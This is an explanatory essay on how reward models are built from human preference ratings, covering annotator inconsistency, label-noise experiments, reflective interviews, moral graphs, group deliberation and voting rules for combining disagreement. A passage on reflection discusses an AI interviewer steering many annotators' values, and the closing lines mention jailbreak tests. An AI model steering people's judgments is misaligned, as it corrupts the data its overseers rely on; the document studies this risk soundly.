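Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets: PRISM, the international collection of rated conversations, and PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. They found pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

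The PRISM rate is uncertain. A check in an appendix, using about 43,900 similar pairs, gives a rate of 55%. The prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, but the chatbot's replies were identical in only 65. In the rest, the person may have given different scores because they thought one reply was better.

The researchers then examined the 44 cases in which the prompt, reply and model were all the same. The scores differed by an average of 35 points. They classified each case by hand:

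| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | Someone rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | Someone rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact, such as inattention | 4 (9%) | Someone rated a reply that only repeated the user's question 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Someone rated a reply condemning people who lead insurrections 63 and 85 |

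Because the researchers selected only inconsistent cases, the 57% doesn't estimate the share of all ratings that are non-attitudes. They also classified cases partly by content, reasoning that nobody could plausibly have a strong preference about a greeting, so the finding that greetings produce non-attitudes is partly a result of the method. Only four cases concerned contested values, of which three were constructed preferences, one was a genuine but unsettled preference, and none was a non-attitude. The study is therefore weak evidence that people answer moral questions without any view, and somewhat better evidence that they form their views as they answer.

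PluriHarms tested the effect of wording with three pairs of prompts that it treated as equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. For one pair, about finding weaknesses in software, 22.2% of annotators had a difference that large, but the average ratings were almost identical (48.2 and 49.3). The individual differences largely cancelled out, so a company with 100 annotators would have reached nearly the same average with either wording.

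For a pair of prompts about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. More annotators wouldn't remove that difference, because the wording shifted many people's answers in the same direction. But the two prompts may not be fully equivalent. One includes ignoring alarms, while the other includes maximising power output, which might sound like a less sinister aim. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

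### Why consistent annotators seemed stricter

Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of annotators also rated harm 13 points higher on average. The researchers conclude that inconsistency makes the combined ratings more permissive.

The measure of inconsistency in this analysis is based on each annotator's ratings of different prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm, rather than on repeated questions. It is the variance of those ratings divided by the variance expected in random groups of the same annotator's ratings. An annotator who sees real differences between prompts on a theme can therefore appear inconsistent.

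A ceiling effect could also make strict annotators look consistent. Two annotators might agree on which prompts are worse but differ in how strict they are. The lenient one rates five prompts 40, 55, 70, 85 and 100. The strict one considers each prompt 30 points worse, but the scale stops at 100, so she rates them 70, 85, 100, 100 and 100. The variance is 450 for the lenient annotator and 144 for the strict one, even if both would repeat their ratings exactly.

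Comparing each annotator with her own random groups corrects this only partly. If the strict annotator gives low ratings to harmless prompts on other themes, the ratings in her random groups still vary a lot, and her ratings of harmful prompts look unusually consistent by comparison. Some prompts had average ratings high enough for this to matter, including two about gaining children's trust online that averaged 79.5 and 85.9. A better test would be to repeat prompts with average ratings near 50 and check whether strict annotators still agreed with themselves more often.

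The 18.6% figure may overstate how often verdicts change when only the inconsistent annotators are removed. In an appendix, the researchers simulate panels of five annotators and compare their majority verdicts with those of panels drawn from everyone. The verdict changed on 17 prompts when the panels contained only consistent annotators, and on 11 when they contained only inconsistent ones. The 18.6% figure may count both sets of changes, since 28 changes would be 18.6% of about 150 prompts. The 17 changes alone would be about 11%.

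Ghafouri and colleagues didn't train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they call filtering's effect on reward models an open question. A company that used their measure might make its chatbot more cautious mainly by discarding lenient annotators. It couldn't avoid the problem by recruiting different kinds of people, because age, politics and the other traits in the data explained little of the inconsistency.

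### Defending a choice one didn't make

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether annotators would notice if someone switched their choices. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of replies from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. After four of the choices, Wu showed each participant the reply they had rejected, told them they had selected it as the better one, and asked why. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and first demonstrated it in 2005 with photographs of faces.

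One participant had chosen a reply that explained how Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. After the swap, the participant praised the rejected reply, which said that Lucifer was a planet, for its specific and accurate information. Language models classified most of the explanations. In 21% of the swaps, the explanation referred to the content of the rejected reply. In 34.5%, it still matched the reply originally chosen, and in 35.5% it was too vague to match either.

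The swaps happened after people had chosen, so they don't show that the original choices were unstable. Participants saw only one reply on the explanation page, with no label saying whether it had been on the left or the right. They may have forgotten which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked, or trusted the website to show the right one. Wu didn't repeat the comparisons, and someone could choose the same reply every time but still miss a swap. The explanations that matched the original choice suggest many people remembered something about it.

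The experiment is more worrying for companies that check quality by asking annotators to justify their answers. An annotator can write a plausible defence of an answer she never gave, so a convincing explanation is weak evidence that she thought carefully before answering.

### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu also trained two reward models, one with 86 million parameters and the other with 2 billion, on HH-RLHF after reversing some of its labels at random. Wu measured the reward signal as the average amount by which a model scored the chosen reply above the rejected one on unaltered test data. The smaller model's signal halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong, and the larger model's halved at about 33%.

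Accuracy hardly changed when few labels were reversed. The smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. A team that checked only accuracy might not notice that anything was wrong.

The Bradley–Terry formula explains the difference. Suppose 95 in 100 people prefer one reply, so that the best-fitting gap is 2.9. If 16% of the labels are reversed at random, the share becomes:

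0.95 × 0.84 + 0.05 × 0.16 = 0.81

The best-fitting score gap falls to 1.4, about half its original size. The same reply still scores higher, so a test that counts only which reply wins will show no change.

A smaller gap may not be a serious loss. If every gap shrank by half, a company could get the same replies by halving β, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the chatbot's earlier behaviour. But features unrelated to quality may become relatively more important. In Wu's smaller model, the correlation between a reply's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 when 30% of them were reversed.

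To see the effect on a chatbot's output, Wu generated 64 replies to each of 200 prompts and had each reward model choose the best. A model trained on the original labels then graded the choices. When half the labels were reversed, the reward model's choices from 64 replies were graded no better than random picks, although its own scores for them kept rising as it had more replies to choose from. Checking accuracy would have revealed the problem in this extreme case, however, because accuracy had fallen by 17.4 points, to chance.

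Real annotators' inconsistencies may be more harmful than random errors because they tend to occur on close calls. Wu reversed the 30% of pairs where the two replies had the most similar scores, which nearly destroyed the reward signal in both models. Reversing the 30% with the largest differences left it mostly intact. But Wu reversed all the close pairs, whereas participants in the kidney study changed their answers to contested questions only about 14% of the time. An experiment that reversed close pairs at that rate would be more realistic.

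The 14% also should not be compared directly with the 16% that halved the smaller model's signal, because HH-RLHF already contains annotators' ordinary mistakes and Wu's reversals were added to those. The larger model tolerated about twice as many reversals, so the thresholds may differ again for commercial reward models, which are often larger still.

### Shifts that many annotators share

Random changes in individual answers tend to cancel out as a company collects more labels, but a change that affects many annotators in the same direction doesn't. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that working conditions could cause such a change. They predict that annotators under prolonged stress will prefer replies that immediately validate a user's feelings, especially in conversations about distress or loneliness.

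Suppose annotators normally choose the more comforting of two replies half the time, but stress raises this to 65%. If they give 20% of the labels under stress, the overall share is 53%, and the best-fitting reward gap between the replies is 0.12. With β at 0.1, a chatbot that gave the two replies equally often before training would give the comforting one about 77% of the time afterward. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not correct this, because it would only measure the 53% more precisely.

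Annotators who work for the same contractor may also share schedules, instructions and upsetting material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 annotators in groups of 200 could give no more information than 48 independent people if answers within each group had a correlation of 0.1. A company that looked only at the number of annotators would be far too confident in its results.

This is a hypothesis, and the paper presents no data from annotators. Most of the evidence that data workers suffer from stress comes from content moderation, where people repeatedly see violent or abusive material. Nobody has shown that people who compare chatbot replies suffer the same stress, or that it changes their choices.

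An ordinary repeat test could miss the problem, because an annotator under the same stress on both days may give the same answer twice. A company would need to repeat items under different conditions, such as early and late in a shift, or before and after a batch of distressing conversations. It could also check whether annotators' preferences drift during a session, or whether many annotators' answers shift suddenly when the guidelines or workload change. These checks require timestamps and a way to link each answer to an annotator.

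### What to do with an item that fails

What the company should do depends on why people's answers change. If annotators answer at random because an item gives them nothing to judge, the company can drop the item. A scale from 0 to 100 makes little sense for a reply to "Hello". Asking whether the reply is acceptable would be enough.

Dropping uncertain answers is riskier when people are unsure because the case is hard. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who had called a reply "much better" chose it again 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for those who had called it "slightly better". The researchers therefore trained and tested their reward model only on the stronger preferences, which left 291 of 821 judgments. The two percentages came from 46 and 29 comparisons, so the difference could be due to chance. For moral questions, the same rule would remove many of the close cases,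 and the reward model would have to generalize to them from easier ones.

If answers change with the wording, the company should rewrite the question and collect new answers. For example, it could ask whether the reply to the sister would help someone find a person who is hiding from them, instead of whether the reply is "harmful". If the order of the replies affects the answers, the company can show each order to half of the annotators so that the effect cancels out.

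A company can also keep unstable answers but give them less weight. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest multiplying the loss on each annotator's answers by their reliability score. If an annotator scores 0.5, each of their answers moves the reward model half as much as it otherwise would. But this can change the moral content of the data if reliable annotators tend to be stricter, or only appear reliable because they are strict. The company should compare the average verdicts before and after weighting, and look into any large difference.

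Some answers change because the person sees good reasons on both sides. The annotator who thought about stalking on one day and reconciliation on another may understand the question, in which case rewording it won't help. The company can show her both considerations, let her ask for missing facts, and record what she decides after thinking about them. It can then ask her again a week later to see whether her new answer is more stable than her first.

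## Helping people reflect before their answers are recorded

An annotator who sees good reasons on both sides of a question may need more than a few seconds to decide what she thinks. A company could ask her to do an interview with a chatbot, compare values that other people hold, or discuss the question in a group. Each option takes far longer than a click and gives someone else a chance to influence her answer.

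### Interviews about examples

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that interviews one person at a time and uses the conversation as that person's reward model. They call the method interactive-reflective dialogue alignment. In their first study, participants watched a simple computer game in which four agents each own an orchard on a grid, and a blue agent earns points by picking apples. Each participant taught the system what she would count as "respectful" behaviour by the blue agent:

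1. The system sorts recorded episodes of the game into clusters and shows her the most typical episode from each, so that she sees varied behaviour.
2. She writes whether the agent was respectful in each episode, and why.
3. A language model guesses what her verdicts depend on and suggests other things she could consider.
4. She replies to the guess and the suggestions. If she has changed her mind, she can go back and judge the episodes again.
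5. The language model predicts her verdicts on a new set of episodes and asks her about the one it is least certain of.

*Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, gives an example of the third step. The system tells a participant that she seems to care whether the agent stays in its own orchard, then suggests that she also consider whether the agent picks up garbage or steals apples.

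For the last step, uncertainty is 1 minus the difference between the probabilities of "respectful" and "disrespectful". An episode with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 has an uncertainty of 0.90, so the system asks about it before one with 0.95 and 0.05, whose uncertainty is 0.10.

The language model doesn't change. To score a new episode, it reads the whole conversation and a description of the episode, then gives a reward of 1 if "respectful" is more probable and 0 otherwise. Developers can use these rewards to train an agent, but running a large language model on every episode takes a lot of computation, so Blair and colleagues suggest having the model write a scoring program that needs less.

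A company could adapt the method to chatbot replies. It might show an annotator several replies that help people find an estranged brother, a former partner or a birth mother, then ask whether she objects to such help whenever the missing person may be hiding. A language model would then use the transcript to help it score other replies about privacy. Blair and colleagues leave this kind of use to future work.

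Their second study used the Moral Machine's dilemmas about self-driving cars. In both studies, participants labelled 50 cases after the dialogue, and the researchers tested the reward models on 20 cases not used for training. The comparison system chose examples the same way and asked for explanations, but skipped the reflective exchange.

| | Respect in the apple game | Self-driving car dilemmas |
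|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 9 |
| Accuracy with reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Accuracy without it | 59% | 53% |
| Gain (95% interval) | 9 points (5 to 13) | 12 points (4 to 27) |
| Small neural network trained on 30 of the person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Small neural network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |
| Average length of the dialogue | 16 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Average time to label 50 cases | 14 minutes | 12 minutes |

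The apple game's accuracy figures give equal weight to respectful and disrespectful episodes, so always giving the more common answer would score 50%. In the second study, a gain of 12 points means two or three more correct predictions out of 20 per person. With only nine participants, the true gain could be small or very large.

Accuracy here means predicting the labels the same person gave after the dialogue, so a higher score doesn't show that her judgments improved. Steering participants could even raise the score. If the system persuaded a participant to care about garbage, her later labels would reflect that concern, and the transcript would help predict them.

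Much of the gain may have come from people explaining their views better rather than changing them. Only seven of the 21 participants in the first study, and one of the nine in the second, judged their examples again. Blair and colleagues found that the dialogue helped even when people's opinions did not change. A builder who wants to know what an annotator already thinks could still find the dialogue useful.

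For the car dilemmas, ordinary labels worked better than the dialogue and took less time. At the participants' average pace, 30 labels would take about seven minutes, and a network trained on them reached 79% accuracy, compared with 65% for the dialogue. The comparison favours the network because it received the facts of each dilemma as 26 numbers. Networks that had to learn from pictures of the dilemmas reached 67% when trained on one person's labels. The dialogue system also ran on OpenAI models that are now several generations old.

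The interviews look more promising for the apple game, where people meant different things by "respectful". One participant considered only whether the agent stayed in its own quarter of the grid, while three others each considered seven features. The network trained on everyone's labels did no better than chance, despite having 21 times as many examples as each individual network.

### From an answer to a moral graph

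Blair and colleagues' method produces a separate reward model for each person. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) propose a way to combine many people's values into one structure, which they call a moral graph. Participants are first interviewed about what matters to them, then vote on how their values relate.

In the interview, GPT-4 asks what a chatbot should consider when it answers a difficult question. People often begin with a slogan or a rule, so GPT-4 asks about choices they have made, or what someone they admire would pay attention to. It then removes considerations that are only a means to something else. Klingefjord and colleagues give the example of choosing a restaurant for a meal with a close friend. Whether the restaurant is open matters only because you need somewhere to eat, but wanting a setting that allows intimacy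 reflects something you value about friendship.

Suppose the annotator who judged the advice about the mother with dementia starts by saying "lying is wrong". GPT-4 asks about a time when she had to tell someone a painful truth. She remembers considering whether her friend could do anything with the news, and whether he was asking for information or comfort. GPT-4 turns this into a values card with a title (perhaps "Truth someone can use"), a short summary, and a list of what she pays attention to. She can edit the card until she is satisfied.

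The second stage is to work out which values are wiser in a particular context. Klingefjord and colleagues define one value as wiser than another if a person who learns to follow the first no longer needs the second in that context. The wiser value might clarify what was important about the other, or balance it with another concern.

GPT-4 writes a short story about someone who moves from one value to the other. A son might start with "Plain honesty" and tell his mother every evening that her husband is dead. Later he notices that she can't use the news, and adopts "Truth someone can use". Participants read the story and answer "yes", "no" or "not sure" to whether he became wiser. If a majority agrees that he did, the graph gains an arrow from the first value to the second, labelled with a context such as "when caring for someone who is losing their memory".

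To find the leading values in each context, the researchers use PageRank, a method Google developed to rank web pages. A value scores highly if people judge it wiser than other high-scoring values. Suppose 40 people agree that value A is wiser than B, and 12 agree that D is wiser than A. If the researchers counted votes, A would win by 40 to 12. With PageRank's usual settings, D scores highest (0.47, compared with 0.34 for A and 0.18 for B) because it also benefits from the support for A. This lets a less familiar value overtake a popular one, but it assumes that people who consider A wiser than B would also consider D wiser than B.

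### What the 500-person trial found

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the process with 500 Americans whose age, sex and politics matched the national population. Participants chose one of three questions: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, and one about what weapons the January 6 rioters used. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% finished with a values card. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 85 values and 100 arrows.

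Participants liked the process. About 89% felt well represented. After seeing one value that others had voted wiser than their own and one that others had voted less wise, 89% thought their own value's position was fair. About 70% agreed that they had learned something about other people's values.

The researchers also looked for signs that relevant experience influenced the result. In 60 conversations, participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The value they expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank order as more people took part, but fell slightly when the researchers counted only direct votes. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it concerns one value that appeared in only about 13 (22%) of those conversations.

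Participants selected values from their own question 38.2% of the time, and values from the other two questions 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values generalise to new situations. But a value that fits abortion advice and a homework question equally well may be too broad to guide a chatbot in either case.

The graph had only one small cycle, a loop in which, for example, A is wiser than B, B is wiser than C, and C is wiser than A. The researchers treat this as evidence that the public's judgments were coherent. However, GPT-4 chose which pairs of values to connect and wrote each story as a plausible gain in wisdom. If it ordered the values consistently and participants usually agreed with its stories, few cycles would appear even if the participants had no consistent order of their own.

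A company could train a chatbot on the graph in two ways. It could identify the context of each message, look up the leading value, and have annotators or a language model rate how well each reply follows it. Or it could generate one reply for each value and train a reward model to give a higher score to the reply based on the wiser value. Klingefjord and colleagues propose both methods but did not test them. They illustrate the idea with a conversation in which GPT-4 looked up relevant cards before answering, which involved no training.

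A later model, Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B* (2024), came close to testing the moral graph that the 500 participants made. Edelman and Klingefjord trained this version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to mark which values influenced each part of its answers, but the training conversations were synthetic, so the model doesn't test the participants' graph. On the project's grant page, *Wise AI*, Klingefjord promised an evaluation by crowdworkers and an academic paper, but his final report there gives no results, and the model has no accompanying paper. It is still unknown whether people would prefer a chatbot trained on their moral graph, or judge its advice wiser.

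### Reflecting in groups

Group deliberation exposes people to reasons they might not think of alone. The political scientist James Fishkin proposed the deliberative poll in 1988 to estimate what the public would think if it had more information and time. A random sample of people answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small moderated groups and questions experts who disagree with one another. The participants then answer the questionnaire again.

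*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a poll of more than 500 American voters who spent a long weekend discussing five national issues. Their policy views became much less polarised. A control group answered the same questions before and after the weekend but did not join the discussions, so the researchers could separate the effect of the event from changes in public opinion.

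A company that collects answers before and after a group discussion could train its reward model on the later set. Suppose 60% of participants prefer reply A to reply B at first, and 80% do afterwards. The best-fitting gap between the two replies' reward scores grows from 0.41 to 1.39. The larger gap reflects participants' considered judgment if they changed their answers because they learned something, but if they did so to fit in with the group, the reward model learns the effect of social pressure as a stronger preference.

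Researchers at Google DeepMind used language models to make group deliberation faster. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, called their system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Groups of about five people discussed public questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

1. Each person had five minutes to write an opinion privately.
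2. A language model wrote many possible group statements. A personalised reward model predicted how each participant would rank them, and the system used those rankings to hold a simulated election.
3. Participants ranked the leading statements, and each wrote a private critique of the winner.
4. The system wrote revised statements in response to the critiques, and participants ranked those too.
5. Participants chose between the winning original statement and the winning revision.

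A group could finish three questions in about an hour. The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, including a demographically representative virtual citizens' assembly.

In one experiment, the researchers randomly chose one member of each of 75 groups to compete with the machine at writing statements, and promised them a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statements 56% of the time. The machine's statements were about 20 words longer on average, but participants' endorsement of them was still stronger when the researchers controlled for length. The human mediators had no chance to revise their statements after a critique, so the experiment compares first drafts, not the full mediation process.

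In three other sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had worked on it, so Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, but some of the revised statements came from a version of the machine that was not given the critiques. Participants ranked the statements that used their critiques above those that didn't, which suggests that the content of the critiques mattered as well as the effort of writing them.

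The researchers measured agreement within a group as the difference between the shares of members on each side. A group that splits 80 to 20 scores 60 points, and an evenly split group scores zero. Agreement rose after discussions through the machine, but not when people exchanged views directly. Support for the majority position also increased. The score would be the same whether the minority found the majority's reasons convincing or gave in.

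The Habermas Machine is an example of training on deliberation, because its developers used people's ratings to improve its language model and reward model. But they trained those models to produce statements that a group would endorse, which is a different skill from giving good moral advice. A company could use the final statements as standards for judging chatbot replies, or ask participants to judge the replies after the discussion.

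Other AI projects have used group input to set policy or write principles. In 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on AI chatbots with about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants rated proposals for how chatbots should behave. Their ratings could guide a company, but they don't judge individual replies. Anthropic has trained a model on principles drawn from public input, but the participants voted on one another's statements instead of discussing them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that few experiments have tested how well language models support deliberation.

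### When reflection becomes steering

An interviewer, a story or a group can change someone's answer without helping her think more clearly. In the apple study, participants said the system's suggestions had changed what they meant by respect. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people's votes. In the citizens' assembly, different groups tended to move in the same direction on controversial issues.

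Steering is a particular problem in training data because the same chatbot may interview every annotator. If it tends to suggest privacy concerns, thousands of people may become a little stricter about privacy. The company might then train its next chatbot on values that its previous one helped create, and describe them as the public's considered judgment.

Defenders of these methods can reply that first answers also depend on how the question is worded, and that a transcript at least lets an auditor see what the interviewer suggested. The second point is a good reason to keep transcripts, but neither point excuses a biased interviewer.

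People also don't accept every suggestion. Some of Blair and colleagues' participants kept their original views throughout. In the Habermas Machine experiments, the statements changed participants' opinions, but participants' critiques also changed the statements. Tessler and colleagues report that biases in the AI didn't explain the shifts in opinion. This addresses one source of steering but doesn't rule out pressure to join the majority, whose position the statements largely followed.

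Another defence is that participants approve of the result, as they did in the moral graph trial. Their approval matters, but people may approve of a view because they have just spent 15 minutes forming it. When Wu swapped participants' choices, some even defended answers they had never given.

### Checks that separate reflection from steering

A company could test for steering by using interviewers that lean in opposite directions. Suppose half of all annotators initially think a chatbot should explain how to search property records for an estranged brother's address. The company randomly assigns 200 annotators to two interviewers. Both give the same facts, but one emphasises the chance of reconciliation and the other the brother's safety.

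If 70% approve after the first interview and 40% after the second, the choice of interviewer accounts for the 30-point difference, and the company has no single reflected answer to train on. If the figures are 66% and 64%, the interviewers' opposite leanings made little visible difference, and facts that both supplied may explain the rise from 50%. With 100 people in each group, however, the difference has a margin of error of about 13 points. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take about 700 people per group. The interviewers should also run on different language models, since two copies of the same model may share a bias despite their opposite instructions.

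*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people rely on AI advisers, uses a design that would make this test more informative. Its 121 participants filled in a questionnaire about their values and received advice on dilemmas in which two values conflict. For each dilemma, the researchers prepared four replies, pairing each of the two recommendations with each of the two values as the reason. A company could use the same design to see whether annotators respond to the interviewer's reasons or simply adopt its verdict. If annotators followed the verdict whatever the reason, that would suggest they were deferring to the interviewer.

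Delayed retests can show whether a new answer lasts. Blair and colleagues collected their labels right after the dialogue, when the system's suggestions were still fresh. In *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025), participants played a role-playing game about privacy and answered ten yes/no questions a few days later, including whether they would scan a QR code to get a discount. The researchers checked whether a language model could predict those answers from what people had done in the game.

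To measure change, a company would need each person's answers from before the conversation, straight after it and about a week later, plus a control group that had no conversation. On contested kidney choices, people's answers would differ on about 24% of repeats even if nobody tried to change their minds. A new answer that lasts longer than this variation would predict is less likely to be a passing effect of the interview. It could still result from steering, because people can remember a misleading argument for years.

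At the later session, the company can show the annotator both her answers and her reasons for each, and ask which answer it should use. It should vary the order and not say which answer came first, so that she doesn't choose the newer one just to justify the time she spent on it. She should also be able to choose neither.

Some smaller checks can locate the source of a change:

- Have some annotators spend the same amount of time on the question without an interviewer. If their answers change just as much, the extra time may explain the result.
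- Write each moral graph story in both directions. If most readers agree that a person became wiser by moving from honesty to kindness, and other readers agree about the reverse, the story is doing the work.
- Search the transcript for who first mentioned each consideration. A new answer that depends entirely on the interviewer's suggestions deserves a closer look.
- Check any factual claim that changed people's minds. If the interviewer said that most stalkers use property records and this is false, the company should correct the claim and ask again.
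- In group discussions, collect a private answer after the group has finished and compare it with what the person said publicly.

The company should store the first answer, the transcript and the later answer separately. If it finds that an interviewer was leading people, it can discard the affected later answers and use the first ones. If it had overwritten the first answers, it would have to collect new ones from annotators whose views the interview may already have changed.

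## Combining the answers of people who disagree

Annotators can know the facts, think carefully and still disagree. The company then has to turn their answers into a training target. Suppose ten annotators compare two replies to the woman who wants to find her estranged brother. Seven choose reply A, which explains how to search property records, and three choose reply B, which suggests asking a relative to pass on a letter.

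### One winner or a share

The company could use a majority label, which records A as the better reply and drops the three votes for B. The loss on this label is 0.31 when A's score is 1 higher than B's, 0.05 when it is 3 higher and 0.007 when it is 5 higher. A larger gap always lowers the loss, so the gap keeps growing until training ends or a separate penalty on large scores limits it.

A soft label records the share of annotators who chose A, which is 0.7:

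loss = −0.7 × log P(A preferred) − 0.3 × log P(B preferred)

This loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7, so the reward gap settles at ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Widening the gap to 5 would raise the loss from 0.61 to 1.51. Training on the ten answers separately gives the same best-fitting gap, so a company that trains on every individual answer is in effect using soft labels.

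Suppose seven of ten annotators vote for answer A and three vote for B. Whether to record only the majority's choice or the full split depends on why the company asked them. If the annotators are judging on the designers' behalf, Coyne thinks a single label is often suitable, because the designers have one policy and the three votes for B are probably mistakes. A majority label can also be reasonable when annotators independently estimate a fact and each is more likely to be right than wrong. If the company wants to know what a community thinks, it needs the 70–30 split, which a majority label doesn't record.

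When annotators have authority because they represent the public, Coyne treats the choice of how to combine their answers as a question of fairness. Majority rule is the usual way to settle a dispute, and people have more reason to accept losing a vote if they can expect to win others. If different people make up the minority each time, a series of 70–30 votes puts each person on the winning side about 70% of the time. If the same 30% lose every vote, majority labels remove their views from the data.

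Soft labels are imprecise when few people answer. If seven out of ten people prefer A, the true share who prefer A could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 89%. Soft labels also don't ensure that users will see the disagreement, because a small β (a weak penalty for departing from the chatbot's earlier behaviour) can still turn a 70–30 split into nearly uniform advice.

### Three replies and two possible winners

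A third reply, C, refuses to help. Of 100 annotators, 60 rank the replies A, B, C. The other 40 worry that the brother may be hiding from his sister, and rank them B, C, A. The table gives the percentage of annotators who prefer the reply in each row to the reply in each column.

| | Over A | Over B | Over C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: explain the search | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B: suggest a letter | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
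| C: refuse | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each of the other replies. But if the company trains a reward model on the individual choices, with equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, B gets the highest score. The best fit puts B 0.31 above A and 1.55 above C. The model predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, although only 40% do. If a chatbot began by giving the three replies equally often and was trained on these scores with β at 0.1, it would give B about 95% of the time.

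The error occurs because the Bradley–Terry model gives each reply only one score, and no three scores can reproduce all the percentages in the table. The best fit reproduces each reply's average win rate. The model predicts that B wins 58% of the time against A and 82% against C, which averages to 70%, as in the data. Ranking options by their average win rate is known as the Borda count.

If the company first replaces the answers for each pair with a majority label, A comes first. This is the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head votes they win. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that many prominent projects convert answers to majority labels before training. This conversion can therefore determine whether the chatbot explains the search, even though it looks like routine data cleaning.

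Both results are defensible. More people want A than any other reply, but 40% consider it the worst, while nobody puts B last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable options, and that critics accuse it of rewarding blandness. A compromise seems attractive when a stranger's safety may be at risk, but less so if the chatbot avoids every clear moral answer because some people strongly object.

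B also comes first only because C is among the answers, even though nobody ranked C first. Without C, A's score would be 0.41 higher than B's. Duplicates can change the result too. Suppose the company samples four nearly identical versions of A, and annotators split evenly between them. Each version then wins 54% of its comparisons on average and B wins 52%, so A moves back into first place although nobody has changed their mind. Chatbots often produce several wordings of one answer, so this could easily happen by accident.

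Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that weights each reply by how much of the space of possible replies lies closest to it. Four versions of A would then count for roughly a quarter each, and B would lead again. The proof that near-duplicates no longer matter assumes a fixed measure of distance between replies, and that people's preferences change gradually with that distance. Moral judgments may change more abruptly. For example, adding "unless he has asked you not to contact him" barely alters the wording of A, but it might satisfy many of the people who objected.

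### When the reward model can't see why people differ

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved a general version of this result in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but isn't part of the reward model's input. It could be the annotator's identity, the instructions she received or her mood. In the example, it is whether an annotator belongs to the group of 60 or the group of 40.

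Their theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair of replies equally likely to appear, and a reward model that can give each reply any score. Under those conditions, the scores rank the replies in the same order as the Borda count. Real projects have limited data and compare some kinds of reply much more often than others, so the Borda count only approximates what their reward models learn.

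Siththaranjan and colleagues ask whether this order matches the average benefit to users. They imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to university. Its users say whether they want information about Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students in the United States. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20% of users who need it and inconveniences everyone else by 1 point. Including it benefits users by 1.2 points on average, but 80% of the clicks are against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

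The two orders do match if people's departures from the average follow the same random pattern for every reply. This might be true of careless clicks, but it isn't true in the Pell Grant case, where the benefit depends on income. The researchers also proved that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from any number of comparisons, because a click doesn't record how much someone gains.

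It isn't obvious that a company should count strength of feeling on moral questions. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. An annotator who feels strongly that families belong together may judge the brother's safety no better than one who is mildly worried about it.

Because of the link to the Borda count, annotators can also benefit from lying. If the 60 people who favour A pretended to prefer the refusal (C) to the letter (B), the average win rates would be 60% for A, 40% for B and 50% for C. They would get their first choice by misreporting a comparison that didn't involve it. Paid annotators have little reason to coordinate like this, but campaigners might do so if a company invited the public to vote on its chatbot's behaviour.

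### Predicting the spread of opinion

Siththaranjan and colleagues' alternative, distributional preference learning, gives each reply a range of possible scores instead of a single number. One version predicts an average μ and a spread σ:

P(A preferred) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. A wider spread brings the probability closer to one half, so the model can represent a reply that some people love and others reject. A second version divides the range of scores into steps and predicts the probability of each.

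The researchers tested both on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset, in which some annotators chose the more helpful reply and others the more harmless one. They hid from the models which criterion each annotator had used. They checked how often each model rated a harmful reply above a safe one after a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a chatbot misbehave.

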